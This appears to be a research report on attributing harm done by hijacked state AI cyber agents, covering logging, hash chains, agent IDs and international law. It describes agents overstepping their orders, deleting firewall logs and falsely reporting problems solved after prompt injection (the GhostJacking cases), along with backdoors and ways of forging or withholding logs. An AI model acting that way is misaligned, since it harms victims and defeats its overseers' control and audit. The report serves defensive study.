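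The value of staging a hijacking depends on how much it lowers the chance of punishment. In this invented example, the attack is worth 10 to State A, and punishment would reduce its payoff by 20. If *p* is the chance of punishment, the expected payoff is 10 − 20*p*. At *p* = 0.7 this is −4, so State A does better by leaving the port alone. If staging a hijacking reduces the payoff by 1 but cuts *p* to 0.3, the expected payoff is 10 − 1 − 6 = 3, so State A does better by attacking.

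If State A will attack anyway, staging is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of punishment by more than 0.05. To make attacking better than doing nothing, staging must bring that chance below 0.45. State B can keep the chance higher by giving little weight to a log that State A could have altered, as in the earlier Bayesian calculation.

The gain is fragile, as a few changes to the example show.

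| State A's situation | Calculation | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It attacks without a cover story | 10 − 20 × 0.7 | −4 |
| It stages a hijacking | 10 − 1 − 20 × 0.3 | 3 |
| There is a 25% chance that somebody exposes the staging, and punishment is then certain | 10 − 1 − 20 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.3) | −0.5 |
| Nobody exposes it, but State A pays 5 for poor security whenever it escapes punishment | 10 − 1 − 20 × 0.3 − 5 × 0.7 | −0.5 |
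| It has used the excuse before, and staging cuts the chance only to 0.5 | 10 − 1 − 20 × 0.5 | −1 |

With these figures, a 21% chance of exposure is enough to cancel the gain, so staging seems unwise against a capable investigator. But State A would act on its own estimate of that chance, and governments that plan secret operations may be too confident that the operations will stay secret.

### How secrecy weakens the limits

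A state accused of a cyberattack can usually take the simpler option of denying everything. After Anthropic reported that a group linked to China had used Claude for espionage, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington said that tracing cyberattacks was complex. He accused the United States of using cybersecurity to "smear and slander" China, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank.

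Unlike such a denial, a claim of hijacking admits that the operator's agent was in the victim's network and that the operator failed to secure it. State A could refuse to discuss the agent's purpose or who ran it, but it would still have conceded that the agent was its own, which is usually the hardest thing for investigators to prove. It would also have told other hackers that its agents may be worth attacking. The admission does State A much less harm if State B can already prove that the agent was State A's, so a false claim is most tempting in that case.

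If State A claims that its agent was hijacked, it can expect demands for records, but secrecy gives it a strong reason to refuse. The agent's log could reveal its other targets, its methods and weaknesses it can exploit in foreign systems. An honest cyber command would also want to protect this information, so refusing to share the whole log is only weak evidence of lying.

State B can avoid some of this by asking only for the hostile text, the address of the page and the time the agent read it. State A could share these without revealing much about its own methods, because by its own account State C wrote the text and already knows its contents. If State A publicly names State C but won't share even these details, secrecy is a poor excuse. The address might reveal another network that State A was spying on, but State A could still share the text.

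Repeating the excuse should make it less convincing. After a second supposed hijacking, State B would suspect that State A was lying, or at least that it kept sending out agents it couldn't secure. But a secretive state may make its claim privately to each victim, and a new victim wouldn't know about the earlier claims unless the governments shared them. State A could also blame a different cause each time, such as a web page in the first case and a stolen password in the next.

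Secrecy can hurt an innocent operator as well. If State C did hijack State A's agent, some of the best evidence against State C may be in State A's log. A government that never shows its records can't easily use them to clear itself, which makes its agents attractive targets for anyone who wants to frame it.

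## Logs that can support attribution

State A's log can help clear or convict State A only if the agent's software recorded the right things and State B can tell whether anyone changed the record. State A has to arrange both before the attack.

### The minimum record

Developers usually keep logs to fix faults, and these can leave out what matters most in an attribution dispute. OpenClaw, for example, doesn't save the exact text its model received. To tell the five explanations apart, investigators would need at least the following.

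| Field | What to record | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model and software version | Fingerprints of the model's weights, the agent's software and its tools, with their settings | Is State B testing the agent that acted, and had anyone altered it? |
| Operator's instructions | The system prompt, every task and every later change | What did the operator ask for? |
| Inputs and their sources | The full text the model received, with the page, file or sender it came from | Did outside text contain an order, and who could have put it there? |
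| Tool calls and results | Each command, its target and the response | What did the agent do, and when did its goal change? |
| Memory changes | The old text, the new text and the step that changed it | Did an earlier hostile message leave a standing order? |
| Credentials used | The account or key behind each order and action, and the machine it came from | Was somebody else posing as the operator? |
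| Human approvals | Who approved a step, and what that person saw at the time | Did anyone knowingly allow the harmful step? |
| Time | A sequence number, and the time from a clock the agent can't change | What came first, and does the order match the victim's records? |

With these fields, investigators can look for a harmful order, trace its source and check whether anyone altered the model or its software. Nothing in the logs directly shows overreach, so investigators infer it when a complete record contains no harmful order from anyone. State A could therefore make an intended operation look like overreach by deleting a single entry.

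*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) is joint guidance that cyber agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published in May 2026. It advises operators to log prompts, tool calls, memory interactions, decisions, actions, retrieved information and changes to an agent's identity or privileges. That list covers most of the table. The guidance doesn't specifically recommend saving the exact text the model received at each step, which investigators would need for a reliable replay.

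The guidance also describes how an agent might destroy its operator's evidence. In its example, a malicious insider asks a software-updating agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person review any request to delete them. For attribution, a separate recording program should sit between the agent and its model and tools, so that a hijacked agent can't skip or reword an entry.

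The agencies warn that agent logs can be very large and repetitive. Storing them is probably much easier than finding the one important sentence in them. Suppose an agent takes 17,600 actions, about as many as Hugging Face recovered, and its model receives 400 kilobytes of text each time. Saving all of that text would take about 7 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card.

### Making later changes visible

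A hash chain links each log entry to the one before it. The recorder takes the previous entry's fingerprint *h*ᵢ₋₁ and the new entry *x*ᵢ, and runs both through a hash function *H* to get a new fingerprint:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *x*ᵢ)

Each fingerprint therefore depends on every earlier entry. In a toy version simple enough to check by hand, the recorder turns each entry into a two-digit number. The first fingerprint is the first entry's number. For each later entry, the recorder multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the new number and keeps the last two digits. After the attack, State A rewrites entry 2 so that the harmless cargo file appears to contain an order to delete the port's schedule.

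| Entry | Number | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An officer asks what cargo moves through the port | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2. The agent reads a cargo file | 35, changed to 53 | 19 | 37 |
| 3. The agent copies the shipping list | 48 | 81 | 07 |
| 4. The agent deletes the scheduling records | 61 | 28 | 10 |

If State A changes the entry but leaves the old fingerprints in place, the check fails at entry 2, where the calculation gives 37 but the log has 19. If State A also recalculates the fingerprints, the altered log is consistent but ends in 10. State B can detect this only if someone outside State A's control already has the original final fingerprint, 28.

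The toy function is easy to defeat. State A could also change entry 3's number to 22, and the chain would end in 28 again. A real hash function prevents this by producing much longer fingerprints with no usable pattern. With SHA-256, a common choice, finding two versions of a log with the same fingerprint by trial would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

Digital signatures add evidence of who made an entry. If the recorder signs each entry with a secret key, State C can't forge entries without stealing the key. But State A has the key and can sign false entries. Signatures from several parties are more useful. A model company could sign each reply it sends, and an officer could sign each order with a key on a personal smart card. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend signing authorised commands. If the order to damage the port had no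 valid signature, that would support the claim that someone used stolen access, unless the officer left the order unsigned to create that impression.

The recorder sends the chain's latest fingerprint to an independent timestamping service, which adds the time, signs both and sends them back without seeing the log. The signature shows that everything up to that fingerprint existed by that time. More frequent timestamps leave less time to forge entries. Suppose the agent reads the hostile text at 14:05 and damages the port at 14:20. With hourly timestamps, the first to cover the text comes at 15:00, so State A has 40 minutes after the damage to invent such a text. With a timestamp every minute, the text is covered by 14:06, before the damage occurs.

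Hardware attestation helps show that the recorder was genuine. As the computer starts, a security chip stores fingerprints of the programs being loaded. The chip signs these fingerprints with a key that ordinary software can't copy, and includes a fresh, unpredictable value so that the operator can't reuse an old signature. State B can't supply that value during a secret operation, but the recorder could use the latest outside timestamp instead. Investigators later compare the fingerprints with those of the approved software. They must still trust the chip's maker and assume that nobody tampered with the chip.

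Attestation currently works better for fixed programs than for agents. In their May 2026 report on detecting autonomous cyber operations, Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe attestation by a model's provider as feasible in controlled cloud systems but not widely deployed. Checking a running agent is further off because its behaviour changes as it calls tools, starts other agents and reads new material.

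### What an unbroken chain cannot prove

A hash chain protects a false entry as well as a true one. In the toy log, entry 1 is an officer's request for information about cargo. If the officer typed it as a cover story and gave the real order by telephone, the first fingerprint would still be valid.

An unbroken chain also doesn't show that the log is complete. Sequence numbers expose a missing entry only if the recorder originally made it. State A could have switched the recorder off for ten minutes, or run a second agent without a recorder. State B can catch some omissions by comparing the log with the port's own records. If the port recorded 300 commands and State A's log has 290, State A needs to explain the missing ten. But the port has no record of orders that officers gave inside State A's cyber command.

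Even a complete and accurate log might not show what the operator wanted. An officer who hopes the agent will break something could give it a vague task and broad permissions without ever writing that hope down. The permissions and approvals in the log would be evidence of the hope, though a careless officer might have made the same choices.

### Agent identifiers

A log kept by State A is of little use to the port until somebody connects the intruder to State A. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose agent IDs to make this easier. An agent ID is a lasting digital token that an agent presents to each service it uses, like a car's number plate.

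Under the proposal, each agent's token would carry a unique identifier, ideally one that services can verify cryptographically. The token would also describe the agent, including its model, its permitted actions and the organisation responsible for it. If one agent starts another, the description can link the two. A trusted registry would issue the identifiers, confirm that they are valid and cancel them if necessary.

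Mittelsteadt and colleagues illustrate this with an invented hospital whose agent submits claims to an insurer. The agent's token names the hospital, the member of staff who authorised the agent and its one permitted task. While submitting a claim, the agent asks for the patient's past insurance records. The insurer sees that the request is outside the agent's declared task, blocks it and contacts the hospital. The hospital then finds in its logs that the agent had read a malicious prompt, which hijacked it. Hugging Face and OpenAI had no such token and made their connection by matching records.

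In that example, the ID led the insurer to the organisation with the relevant logs, but it didn't reveal the hijacking. A hijacked agent still carries its operator's valid ID, so the hijacking shows only in its behaviour.

A hostile operator has no reason to comply. State A's agent was in the port secretly, and an honest ID would have exposed State A as the spy. State A could leave the ID off or use a stolen one. It could also have the agent use an ordinary web browser, where a service may not be able to tell it from a person. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect most agents running on attackers' own models to carry no ID, and they warn that sophisticated attackers could keep changing identities. A stolen ID might also make a convincing false flag, so State B would need to check any ID against other evidence.

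If most legitimate agents carried IDs, the port would at least have reason to look more closely at an agent without one. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments to require or subsidise IDs for agents that deal with critical infrastructure, beginning with finance and healthcare. Competing ID formats could slow adoption. Current methods are better at verifying who operates an agent than what it has permission to do.

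The proposal is more promising when the operator is law-abiding. In the s1ngularity campaign of 2025, attackers used malicious prompts to make harmless agents help steal credentials. State C might similarly hijack a shipping company's agent that has permission to use the port's booking system. With an ID, the port would know which company to call, and the company would have good reason to share its logs.

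### Committing to a secret log in advance

A cyber command won't publish its logs, but it can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of them that reveals nothing about their contents, and later disclose a few entries.

1. The recorder adds a long random number to each entry before taking its fingerprint. Without the random number, State B could guess a likely entry, such as a command containing the port's name, and check whether the fingerprint matched.
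2. The recorder combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and continues until only one fingerprint remains.
3. State A publishes this final fingerprint, with an outside timestamp, while the operation is still going on. It repeats this for each new batch of entries.
4. After an incident, State A gives a trusted examiner the relevant entries, their random numbers and the neighbouring fingerprints needed to recalculate the published one. In a log of 17,600 entries, 15 neighbouring fingerprints are enough for each entry.

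The examiner could be a forensic team from a neutral state that both governments accept. State A might show the team only its officers' instructions, the hostile text with its source, and the agent's next few actions, and keep the rest sealed. If the fingerprint was published before the damage, State A can't have added the text afterwards. In the earlier Bayesian calculation, that lowers the chance of finding the text if State A intended the operation, though State A could still have planted it on an outside website beforehand.

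Intelligence officers would object that even a few entries can expose their methods, and that the examiner might leak them or have spies of its own. The publication times could also show when State A is busy, unless it publishes every minute whether or not an operation is running. A zero-knowledge proof, which establishes a claim without revealing the data behind it, could limit the exposure further. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest such proofs for agent IDs but note that they add complexity and are not yet widely used. They suit exact claims, such as "no officer's instruction contains this port's address", but it is much harder to put a judgment about meaning, such as "no officer wanted the port damaged", into a proof.

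State B's main objection would be that State A could open the hostile text but withhold an officer's order to damage the port. The examiner should therefore choose what to open, and should see every instruction and an unbroken run of entries around the change of goal. State A could also prepare two logs, one with a hostile text and one without, publish fingerprints of both, and later open whichever one helps its case. To rule this out, State A would have to assign each agent to a single series of fingerprints before the agent starts work, and account for every series it has published. It could still run an unregistered agent with no log.

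Governments also have a reason not to adopt this arrangement, because logs that could be used to prove a state's innocence could also be used to prove its guilt. A government that may one day want to order a deniable attack won't want a reliable record of it. The arrangement would appeal most to a state that uses agents only for spying and fears being framed for something worse. If such a state had published fingerprints of its logs and then refused to open even a few entries to an examiner it trusted, that would be much more suspicious than an ordinary refusal to share a secret log.

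### Logs as a way in for attackers

A log that records every input in full also records any hostile text, which an AI agent may later read. In August 2026, the Israeli company Tenet Security demonstrated attacks that plant hostile text in logs, which it calls GhostJacking, at the DEF CON hacking conference. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes attacks through three widely used services.

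In the first, the attacker sends a website a malicious request containing instructions for an AI agent. A firewall from the security company Cloudflare blocks the request and logs it word for word. An analyst then asks an agent to review the event. The agent follows the attacker's instructions, changes the website's settings to redirect visitors to the attacker's domain, and reports the problem as solved. Tenet reports that this worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, although the firewall had blocked every request.

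The second attack used Datadog, a monitoring service. Tenet found more than 2,700 Datadog keys exposed on the internet, and anyone with one can plant a fake urgent alert. An agent that read the alert ran the attacker's command and gave away cloud credentials. The third attack used a false error report to deceive the AI agent of Sentry, a service that tracks software faults. Sentry's agent adopted the attacker's fake fix as its own and passed it to a coding agent, which trusted it and ran the code. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* notes that all of these attacks were controlled laboratory tests.

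GhostJacking also makes State A's story somewhat easier to believe, because it suggests how State C could have got its text into the port without breaking in. If the port logs blocked requests word for word, State C could have sent the text in a request from outside and waited for a spying agent to read the logs. This is only an inference, because Tenet tested agents that worked for defenders. State B could check it, because the port's firewall log should still have the text, the time it arrived and the address that sent it. The address may belong to a rented machine, but State A couldn't have altered the log unless its agent had gained the power to do so.

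IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) recommends that agents which read logs be unable to change anything, that each have its own identity with as few permissions as possible, and that a person approve any action with serious consequences. If a log contains hostile text, operators can keep the original in a sealed store, put its hash in the log's hash chain and give AI tools a summary written by a person. Deleting the text would break the chain and remove what may be the best evidence of a hijacking.

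### What current rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes some uses in employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Under *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. The Act sets a fixed list of fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. For other systems, it gives no specific guidance on what data to record, as the appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* points out. A company could probably comply without keeping the full text its agent read.

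Both the provider of a high-risk system and the organisation using it must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26*. That minimum may be too short for attribution, since the investigation of Turla's use of Iranian tools took two years.

These duties have not started. They were due to apply to many systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days before that date, postponed them. They will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that technical standards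 were missing. By October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published, and it covers quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

State A's agent would be exempt even if State A belonged to the EU. The Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*). The exclusion applies to private contractors as well as public bodies. Its limits are less clear when a system also has civilian uses. National security is difficult to separate from ordinary public security, according to an analysis on Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholars.

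The Five Eyes guidance has no military exemption and mentions defence among the sectors that use agents, but it isn't binding. It also limits agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out breaking into a foreign port. In July, days after OpenAI announced its agents' role in the Hugging Face breach, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice to log agents' actions and outcomes. Separate Australian guidance on government use of AI agents calls for decision records that auditors can check, according to Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI*. It also calls for the secure decommissioning of old agents along with their memory and logs, so investigators would want an agency to keep a copy of those records first.

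The EU excluded military AI from the AI Act because it considers public international law the more suitable framework (Recital 24). Whether State A is responsible for what its agent did to the port therefore depends on the law of state responsibility, regardless of which records State A chose to keep.

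## When a hijacked agent's act is the state's own act

A state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), better known as the Articles on State Responsibility, sets out this two-part test. State A could use its story about State C to argue that the damage wasn't its act, or that the act broke no rule because nobody in State A wanted it. If both arguments fail, it could still plead force majeure, an excuse for events beyond a state's control.

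### Whose acts count as the state's

| Article | Acts that count as the state's | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Acts of a state organ, such as a ministry, a court or the armed forces | State A's cyber command runs the agent |
| 5 | Acts of a person or company that the state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority, while acting in that role | A licensed contractor spies for State A |
| 7 | Acts of an organ or empowered body in its official role, even if it exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions | An officer with orders only to spy shuts down the port |
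| 8 | Acts of private people on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | A criminal gang attacks the port on State A's orders |
| 11 | Acts that the state later acknowledges and adopts as its own | State A endorses a gang's attack and keeps it going |

Article 4 covers State A's cyber command, so State B doesn't have to show that a minister approved the operation or that an officer chose each command. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* that an agent's autonomy makes no difference here, because the rule applies whether a human or a machine performed the action.

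Article 11 attributes conduct to a state that adopts it as its own, and approval alone is not enough. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to keep the hostages. The International Court of Justice held that this turned the occupation into an act of the Iranian state. State A has admitted that the agent was its own, but it has not thereby adopted the damage. It would come much closer to doing so if it left the agent running and used the closed port to bargain with State B.

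### Effective control and overall control

Article 8 matters if State C used private hackers to hijack the agent. The International Court of Justice set a demanding test in 1986, in a case about US support for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras and helped to choose targets. The court held that this support did not make the contras' abuses US acts. That would have required the United States to have effective control of the particular operations in which the abuses happened.

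In the *Tadić* case of 1999, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test, overall control. A state met this test for an organised armed group if it paid for and equipped the group and also helped to plan or coordinate its military activities. As Cassese explains, the International Court of Justice applied effective control in its 2007 judgment on the genocide at Srebrenica and rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility. One reason was that the tribunal had been deciding a different question, whether an armed conflict was international. The court also thought the looser test stretched state responsibility too far.

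Suppose State C pays an organised hacking group, gives it tools for prompt injection and suggests State A's agents as targets, but the group chooses the port itself. State C might have overall control of the group, but it probably doesn't have effective control of the attack. Under the International Court's test, the attack would not be State C's act.

Both tests are about a state's control over people outside its own organs. Pacholska (2022) notes in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* that some scholars have nevertheless argued that a state isn't responsible for a fully autonomous machine unless it has direct and effective control over the machine. That requirement is wrong for a cyber command's own agent, because an operation by State A's officers is a state operation even if State A doesn't have effective control of every action the agent takes.

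### A stolen tool or a disobedient organ

If State C's soldiers steal a gun from State A and fire it at the port, the shots are State C's act. If State C uses a forged order to trick one of State A's soldiers into firing, the shots are still State A's act, because the soldier was acting in an official role. A hijacked agent resembles the gun because it is software with no legal standing, but it also resembles the soldier because it receives instructions, interprets them and can exceed them.

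On the stolen-tool reading, the damage is attributable to whoever controlled the agent at the time. By analogy with Article 7, the agent is still part of State A's operation under the organ reading, even when it departs from its orders. No court has had to choose between these readings.

Calling the agent a tool doesn't necessarily help State A. In *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, Gaeta (2024) argues that even the most autonomous weapon is only a tool, and that its unintended strikes are therefore acts of the state that launched the attack, whatever caused them. For Gaeta, attribution depends on whether the people who deployed the weapon were performing a state function. The Commission's rapporteur, Roberto Ago, had likewise treated attribution as a legal operation, separate from any finding of physical or psychological cause.

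Boutin argued in 2023 that attribution needs a causal link between something a person did and the breach. For most military AI, Boutin finds this link in the decision to deploy the system. But Boutin thinks the link might be too weak for a future system that acts as an independent agent, and suggests treating the system itself as acting under the state's direction or control, as in Article 8. Gaeta replies that if the decision to deploy a nearly autonomous weapon is enough for attribution, the decision to deploy a fully autonomous one should be too.

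Boutin and Gaeta also disagree about Article 7. Boutin suggests it could cover a system that exceeds its orders, but Gaeta says it applies only to organs and bodies with governmental authority, not to anyone who falls under Article 8. On Gaeta's reading, State A would benefit if lawyers classed its agent under Article 8, because it could then argue that an agent acting outside its orders was no longer acting for the state.

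Pacholska proposes to close the gap by treating fully autonomous weapons like state organs. Pacholska says this would be new law. Under existing law, the state is already responsible through the commander who decides to use the weapon. Pacholska worries about fairness to that commander, who might face a court martial because a properly tested weapon malfunctioned. The proposal also relies on a 1949 opinion in which the International Court broadly defined an agent as "any person through whom it acts", a definition written with humans in mind.

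If the agent is like an organ, State A can't escape responsibility just by showing that State C influenced it. The International Law Commission's commentary on Article 7 covers a human equivalent, in which one state bribes another state's official. The state that paid the bribe is responsible, and the official's own state may still be responsible to a third state. Under Article 6, responsibility for an organ can pass to another state only if the first state has put the organ at the other's disposal, which State A did not do.

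Gaeta's view of tools and Pacholska's view of organs therefore lead to much the same conclusion when a state's own officers send an agent on a mission. But both write about weapons that fail, not weapons that an enemy takes over. Boutin's emphasis on human decisions is more useful for hijacked weapons, because someone in State C may have made the decision closest to the damage.

### What the operator and the hijacker could foresee

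In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, Kwik (2024) asks when a hijacker who manipulates an enemy's AI system takes on an attacker's duties under the law of armed conflict, such as the duty to limit harm to civilians. The sunglasses in the title are an example of such manipulation, because they carry a pattern that makes an AI system misidentify what it sees.

Kwik starts from the *Oslo Manual*, a 2020 guide by legal experts. Under its Rule 45, a person who takes control of a weapon system becomes responsible for its use, according to how much control they have and for how long. Someone who only interferes with the system also becomes responsible if they intend it to strike a target they chose, strike civilians, or strike indiscriminately. If they foresee indiscriminate strikes but don't intend them, responsibility stays with the system's owner. Kwik would transfer it to them in that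 case too, because the owner often can't detect the manipulation in time.

On this view, a backdoor is likely to make the hijacker responsible, since it lets them choose when and how the system goes wrong. Poisoning a model is less likely to do so, because the attacker may not know where or when anyone will use it. State C would be responsible if it planted text telling the agent to wipe the port's shipping schedule. It probably wouldn't be if it had poisoned a public dataset years earlier, making some models more aggressive.

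In Kwik's view, the owner must still monitor its system, protect it against manipulation and step in when civilians are in danger, at least where the manipulation is foreseeable and detectable. These are duties in war, and Kwik's test doesn't settle attribution under the Articles. The *Oslo Manual* says that when two sides are fighting over control, it may be impossible to attribute responsibility to either, which would leave State B with nobody to hold responsible for the damage.

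Marques, writing in March 2026, looks instead at what the operator could foresee. States that deploy AI in cyber operations know that attackers poison data and manipulate inputs. A state that fails to prepare for these methods can't claim that their use was unforeseeable and broke the causal chain between its operation and the harm. Marques allows an exception only for highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation.

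The scope of that exception depends on whether the injection's wording or its method must be unprecedented. If new wording is enough, State A could claim the exception nearly every time, because almost every successful injection uses wording that the agent's operator hasn't seen before. If the method has to be new, ordinary prompt injection would never qualify. Marques seems to mean the method, since the argument refers to known techniques. Gaeta would go further and deny that a broken causal chain matters to attribution.

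Kwik and Marques both rely on foreseeability, but they apply it to different states. State C may have foreseen that its text would wreck the port, while State A should have foreseen that somebody might plant such a text. The two states could both be responsible. Under Article 47, if several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, the injured state can hold each of them responsible.

### Applying the two readings

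Overreach is the easiest case. Nobody outside State A tampered with the agent, so the act cannot be attributed to a hijacker. State A sent the agent into the port, and the damage is State A's act on either reading.

The readings lead to different answers in the case of prompt injection. State C chose the target and the harm, which supports the stolen-tool reading. But State A's officers had sent the agent to the port, and it was still on their mission, using State A's credentials, when it read the injected text. The agent looks more like the soldier with the forged order than the stolen gun. The organ reading is more convincing here, and so is Gaeta's, because the job State A gave the agent normally involves reading unfamiliar material.

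A backdoor is harder to classify. If it is in the model and a trigger activates it during State A's mission, the case resembles prompt injection, although State A may have had less chance to notice. If it is in the software and gives State C live control of the agent's machine, State C may be giving every order, and State A may have supplied only the equipment.

State A's defence is strongest when State C has stolen its access. Suppose State C uses a stolen password to start a new agent and send it to the port. Nobody in State A deployed that agent, and a foreign officer doesn't become an organ of State A by using its password, any more than by wearing its uniform. The damage is State C's act on both readings. If State C instead redirects an agent that State A had already sent into the port, the answer is less certain because part of the operation is still State A's.

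A sensible rule would still treat the damage as State A's act if State A's personnel had sent the agent on the operation in which it did the damage and were still running that operation. This should hold even if State C is also responsible. State A chose to put the agent in a foreign network, and it was much better placed than the port to secure the agent.

The main objection is that this rule would reward State C for framing a rival. State C could cause the damage with one paragraph of text and leave State A legally responsible for it. This is a serious objection, but the opposite rule would let a state send poorly secured agents abroad and disclaim responsibility for whatever they did after reading hostile text. State B would then have to find the hijacker before it could hold anyone responsible for the damage. If State C can be identified as the hijacker, holding both it and State A responsible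 seems fairer.

Even if the damage is State C's act alone, the original intrusion into the port is still State A's act. State A may also have breached its due diligence duty, a separate obligation to take reasonable steps against harmful use of its systems.

### When intention matters

The Articles don't generally require intention, but some of the obligations a state may breach do. The clearest example is genocide, which requires an intent to destroy a protected group. Intention therefore usually affects whether State A broke a rule, not whether the act was State A's.

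For the port, the answer depends on which rule State B invokes. The rule against intervention forbids a state from coercing another on matters the other has the right to decide for itself. It is hard to coerce a government by accident, so State A's lack of intention would be a good defence to a claim under this rule. It would be a weaker defence to a claim that State A violated State B's sovereignty by damaging systems on State B's territory, though Britain doubts that sovereignty is a separate rule.

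The ban on the use of force is stricter than the rule against intervention in one respect, because states mostly judge force by its consequences. Marques cites Australia, Estonia, France and the United States, which ask whether a cyber operation had effects like those of a conventional attack, such as deaths, physical destruction or severe disruption of critical infrastructure. In their published positions, states rarely require proof that the attacker specifically intended the harm. A few hours of confused shipping schedules probably wouldn't qualify as a use of force, but a crane collapse that killed dockworkers might.

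Scholars also disagree about whether a state breaches the ban on attacking civilians in armed conflict if it attacks them by honest mistake. Pacholska imagines a base whose defence system mistakes villagers for attackers because they carry machetes. If the commander asks human sentries to check and they make the same reasonable mistake, Pacholska thinks there may be no breach. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission and a British court in 2017 treated the ban as covering intentional attacks. If a fully autonomous system fires without a human check, Pacholska finds a breach, because the commander did not take every practical step to verify the target. Gaeta rejects the exception for honest mistakes in many of the rules of armed conflict.

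When State C hijacks State A's agent, State C's intention isn't State A's. If the agent then causes damage, only State C may have breached a rule that requires intention, even if the act is attributable to both states.

### Force majeure

Article 23 excuses a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event, beyond its control, makes it materially impossible to meet an obligation. A typical example is a storm that blows a military aircraft into another country's airspace. The excuse doesn't apply if the situation is due to the state's own conduct or if the state accepted the risk.

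A hijacking would rarely meet these conditions. Prompt injection is a well-known risk, and State A could have avoided the damage by keeping its agent out of the port. By sending the agent anyway, it arguably accepted the risk. Pacholska notes that a simple mechanical malfunction usually counts as force majeure, but that an overlooked design failure can make a state responsible for inadequate weapons review. An agent that can't reliably distinguish its orders from other text it reads seems closer to a design failure. Gaeta also doubts that a state could easily invoke force majeure when an autonomous weapon strikes the wrong target.

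State A would have a better case if State C had used an entirely new method to get past strong security and seize full control. But then the damage probably wouldn't be State A's act, and State A wouldn't need the excuse. Even if the plea succeeded, Article 27 leaves open whether State A must pay compensation.

### A treaty text that could reward a hijacking claim

Nayak and colleagues propose treaty language for autonomous cyber weapons, meaning systems that choose targets and actions without human approval of each one. A state that authorises such a weapon would be responsible for the harm it causes, even if no human made the targeting decision. The state could avoid responsibility only by showing both that humans had enough control over the system when the state deployed it and that the harm came from an action "outside the system's programmed operational parameters".

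To measure control, Nayak and colleagues score a system from 0 to 1 on how well its operator understands it (*U*), can predict its actions (*P*), can override it (*O*), has time to intervene (*T*) and can audit it afterwards (*A*):

Score = 0.25*U* + 0.25*P* + 0.30*O* + 0.10*T* + 0.10*A*

The score must exceed a threshold that rises with π, the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian. With the chosen settings, the threshold is 0.7π + 0.28, which is 0.875 when π is 0.85 and 0.98 for a wholly civilian target (π = 1), such as a commercial port.

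None of the eleven state operations that Nayak and colleagues scored came close to the required score. The highest, at 0.66, was Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that kept access to US infrastructure for years. A hypothetical, carefully governed defensive system scored 0.91, still too low for a wholly civilian target. Three copies of a language model using the same scoring guide gave that system only 0.80 to 0.82. The researchers describe their weights and settings as illustrative, but on these figures State A could not use the exception for the port.

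The exception could become more important if states improved their controls or negotiated a lower threshold. A hijacked agent almost by definition acts outside its programmed limits, so a believable claim of hijacking would satisfy the second condition. The first condition wouldn't prevent this, because none of the five scores directly measures how well the system resists a takeover, and an agent with an excellent off switch and complete logs could still follow malicious instructions on a web page.

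The main rule has a more immediate problem. It makes the state responsible for autonomous action "within the parameters of its deployment authorisation", so State A could say that it authorised only espionage, not the damage, and wouldn't need the exception. Under Article 7, State A would still be responsible, because an organ that exceeds its authority still acts for the state. But unless the treaty expressly preserved Article 7, State A could argue that the newer and more specific rule replaced it.

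Nayak and colleagues are right to put the burden of proof on the state that deployed the weapon, since it has most of the evidence. But their text would be better if it covered all harm from an operation the state had launched, including harm outside the authorised task. Resistance to hijacking could then be a separate requirement instead of a way to avoid responsibility.

### Private operators and contractors

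A private company's act isn't normally the act of its home state. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but that did not make the intrusion an act of the United States. A company's act becomes the state's own if the state's law gave the company governmental authority (Article 5), if the state instructed, directed or controlled the operation (Article 8), or if the state later adopted the act (Article 11).

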